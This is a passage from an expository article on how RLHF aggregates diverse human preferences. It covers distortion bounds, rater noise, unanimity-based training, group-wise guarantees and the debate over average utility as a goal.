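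In a follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the starting model writes. They study RLHF with clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the language model trains on them. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from the constant. If they differ, it grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$ over a representative range of penalty strengths, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In the example above, if the starting model wrote C once in a million times, $B$ would be about 14.

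*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. That is reassuring for a developer whose raters compare the starting model's own responses, but less so for one who uses a ready-made reward model, because its raters may have compared responses from quite different models.

### What the bounds leave open

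A worst-case bound doesn't show how often bad cases arise, and these bounds depend on $\beta$, which nobody has measured well. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases. This makes $\beta$ about 4.6 and the guarantee for Nash learning 2.34. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse, because their mistakes give less information about how strongly they prefer one response to another.

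The model also assumes that mistakes have no other cause and that $\beta$ is the same for everyone. A careful rater with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can give the same answers equally often. The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the example with the 20% minority, adding 1 to every utility would change no one's choices but would reduce the loss from a factor of 2.5 to 1.11.

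Gölz and colleagues give proofs but no experiments. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between Borda scores and average utility in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated utilities for political groups from their answers, then varied how often each option would appear as an opponent. This changed the Borda order on 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the probability from some options to others was enough to change the order. On one question, about buying an electric car, the Borda count put a middling answer first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The survey asked people what they would do, not what answer would be best for everyone, so these results show that the two orders can differ on real opinions but not how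 much anyone would lose.

### What a second comparison adds

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between A and B. In another, half the people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half do the reverse. If each rater compares A and B once, both populations produce a 50–50 vote. If each rater makes the comparison twice, with independent mistakes, then at $\beta=5$ raters in the indifferent population give the same answer both times in 50% of cases, and raters in the divided population do so in 98.7%.

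The average utilities of A and B are equal in both populations, so someone who cares only about the average doesn't need the second answer here, but someone who wants to know whether a choice will leave half the population unhappy does. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes this distinction precise for raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. In that setting, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Learning how widely utilities vary takes either two comparisons per rater or one graded comparison, in which the rater also says how much better the chosen response is. Many developers already collect such grades.

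Without the assumption about features, a second comparison from each person can still improve the estimate of the average. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers from the same person to different questions, and use it to predict how often someone would answer the same question the same way twice. From this they estimate how much raters disagree, and they add that estimate to DPO's loss as a correction.

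The correction is only approximate. In the divided population, the reward difference (utility difference times $\beta$) is $+5$ for half the raters and $-5$ for the rest, so its variance is 25. The method would estimate a variance of about 3.9, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. This underestimate may be why, in a simulation with 40 possible responses, the correction worked better when the researchers made it stronger than their theory recommends.

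A developer who knows every type of rater can do better. Suppose there are four equally common types, and one rater of each type judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all four choose A rather than all four choosing B are

$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{4}\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\prod_{i=1}^{4}\sigma(-\Delta_i)}=e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the lead that type $i$ gives A over B. Unanimous votes therefore reveal the average lead. If three types value A higher by 1 and the fourth values B higher by 6, A wins most of the individual votes, but B wins 95% of the unanimous ones, and B is indeed better on average.

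The drawback is that only about 2% of the votes in this example are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage.

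The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimity method on 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded votes.

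### Guarantees for groups

Average utility can be high across a population even when some members get a poor result. If half the users value only A and half value only B, any model that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of one half. A model that receives each user's group as input could give everyone their favourite. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, ask what a developer can guarantee to many groups at once when the model has some information about each user.

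If the groups don't overlap, the developer can apply Nash learning to each one separately. But one user may be a parent, a coffee expert and a remote worker, and can receive only one response. Treating every combination as its own group would require up to $2^K$ separate problems for $K$ groups. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a lottery over responses and a weight for each group.
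2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, giving more influence to groups with larger weights.
3. Ask the user for one comparison.
4. For each of those groups, shift the lottery towards the winner, and raise the group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture.
5. After training, serve each new user the average of the mixtures saved along the way.

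With enough data, every group gets at least $1/D(\beta)$ of the average utility that the best single lottery for that group would give. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the limit on drift allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is uninformative about preferences, no algorithm can improve on $D(\beta)$.

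They tested this on two small problems. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the researchers evaluated six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups based on age, expertise and gender. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The algorithms saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured utility with ratings from people left out of training. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group:

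| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, with ties broken at random, so $\beta$ was infinite and the theory set no limit on the loss. The losses were still modest. With noisy choices at $\beta=4$, where the worst-case factor is about 2.07, Nash learning's factors were 1.27 for coffees and 1.32 for answers.

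The coffee results also show that training on the average can hurt a minority. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left the worst-served group further from that group's best lottery than no training did. Both problems had only a few options, though, and the algorithms and the benchmark had to stay fairly close to an even mixture, which keeps the ratios low. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a tenth of the data. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a language model writing free text.

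### Whether average utility is the right goal

All these results treat the highest average utility as the target. The classic argument for this target is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a society's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and people who care how utility is distributed don't find it persuasive. Halpern and colleagues mention Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. In the earlier example of two responses with equal averages, Nash welfare favours the one worth 2 to everyone over the one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest.

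Shirali and colleagues give a more practical argument. Comparisons reveal only differences between utilities, so a developer could add 5 to every utility for the second half of the raters without contradicting any data. The first response would then be worth 2 and 7 to the two halves, and the second response 3 and 6. Nash welfare now favours the second response, and so does a rule based only on the worst-off half. The average utilities of the two responses are still equal. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. They add that the choice of goal is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

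Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average utility while limiting harm, for a model that only chooses between two given responses. They measure each person's utility relative to what a coin toss between the responses would give them. Adding a constant to someone's utility doesn't change this measure, so comparisons can show whether the model leaves that person better or worse off than chance. If raters' utilities are weighted sums of known features, the developer can maximise the average subject to a floor for each person. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below their floor.

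They applied this to their data on people's choices between chatbot responses. Maximising the average left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. So did standard RLHF, which in this setting gives each person the same expected utility as drawing a rater at random for every question and copying that rater's choice. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level. The average fell as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of that drop.

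A developer who sets floors has to decide how much the majority should give up for those few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that standard RLHF already involves a similar decision, because whoever recruits the raters determines how much weight each kind of person gets.
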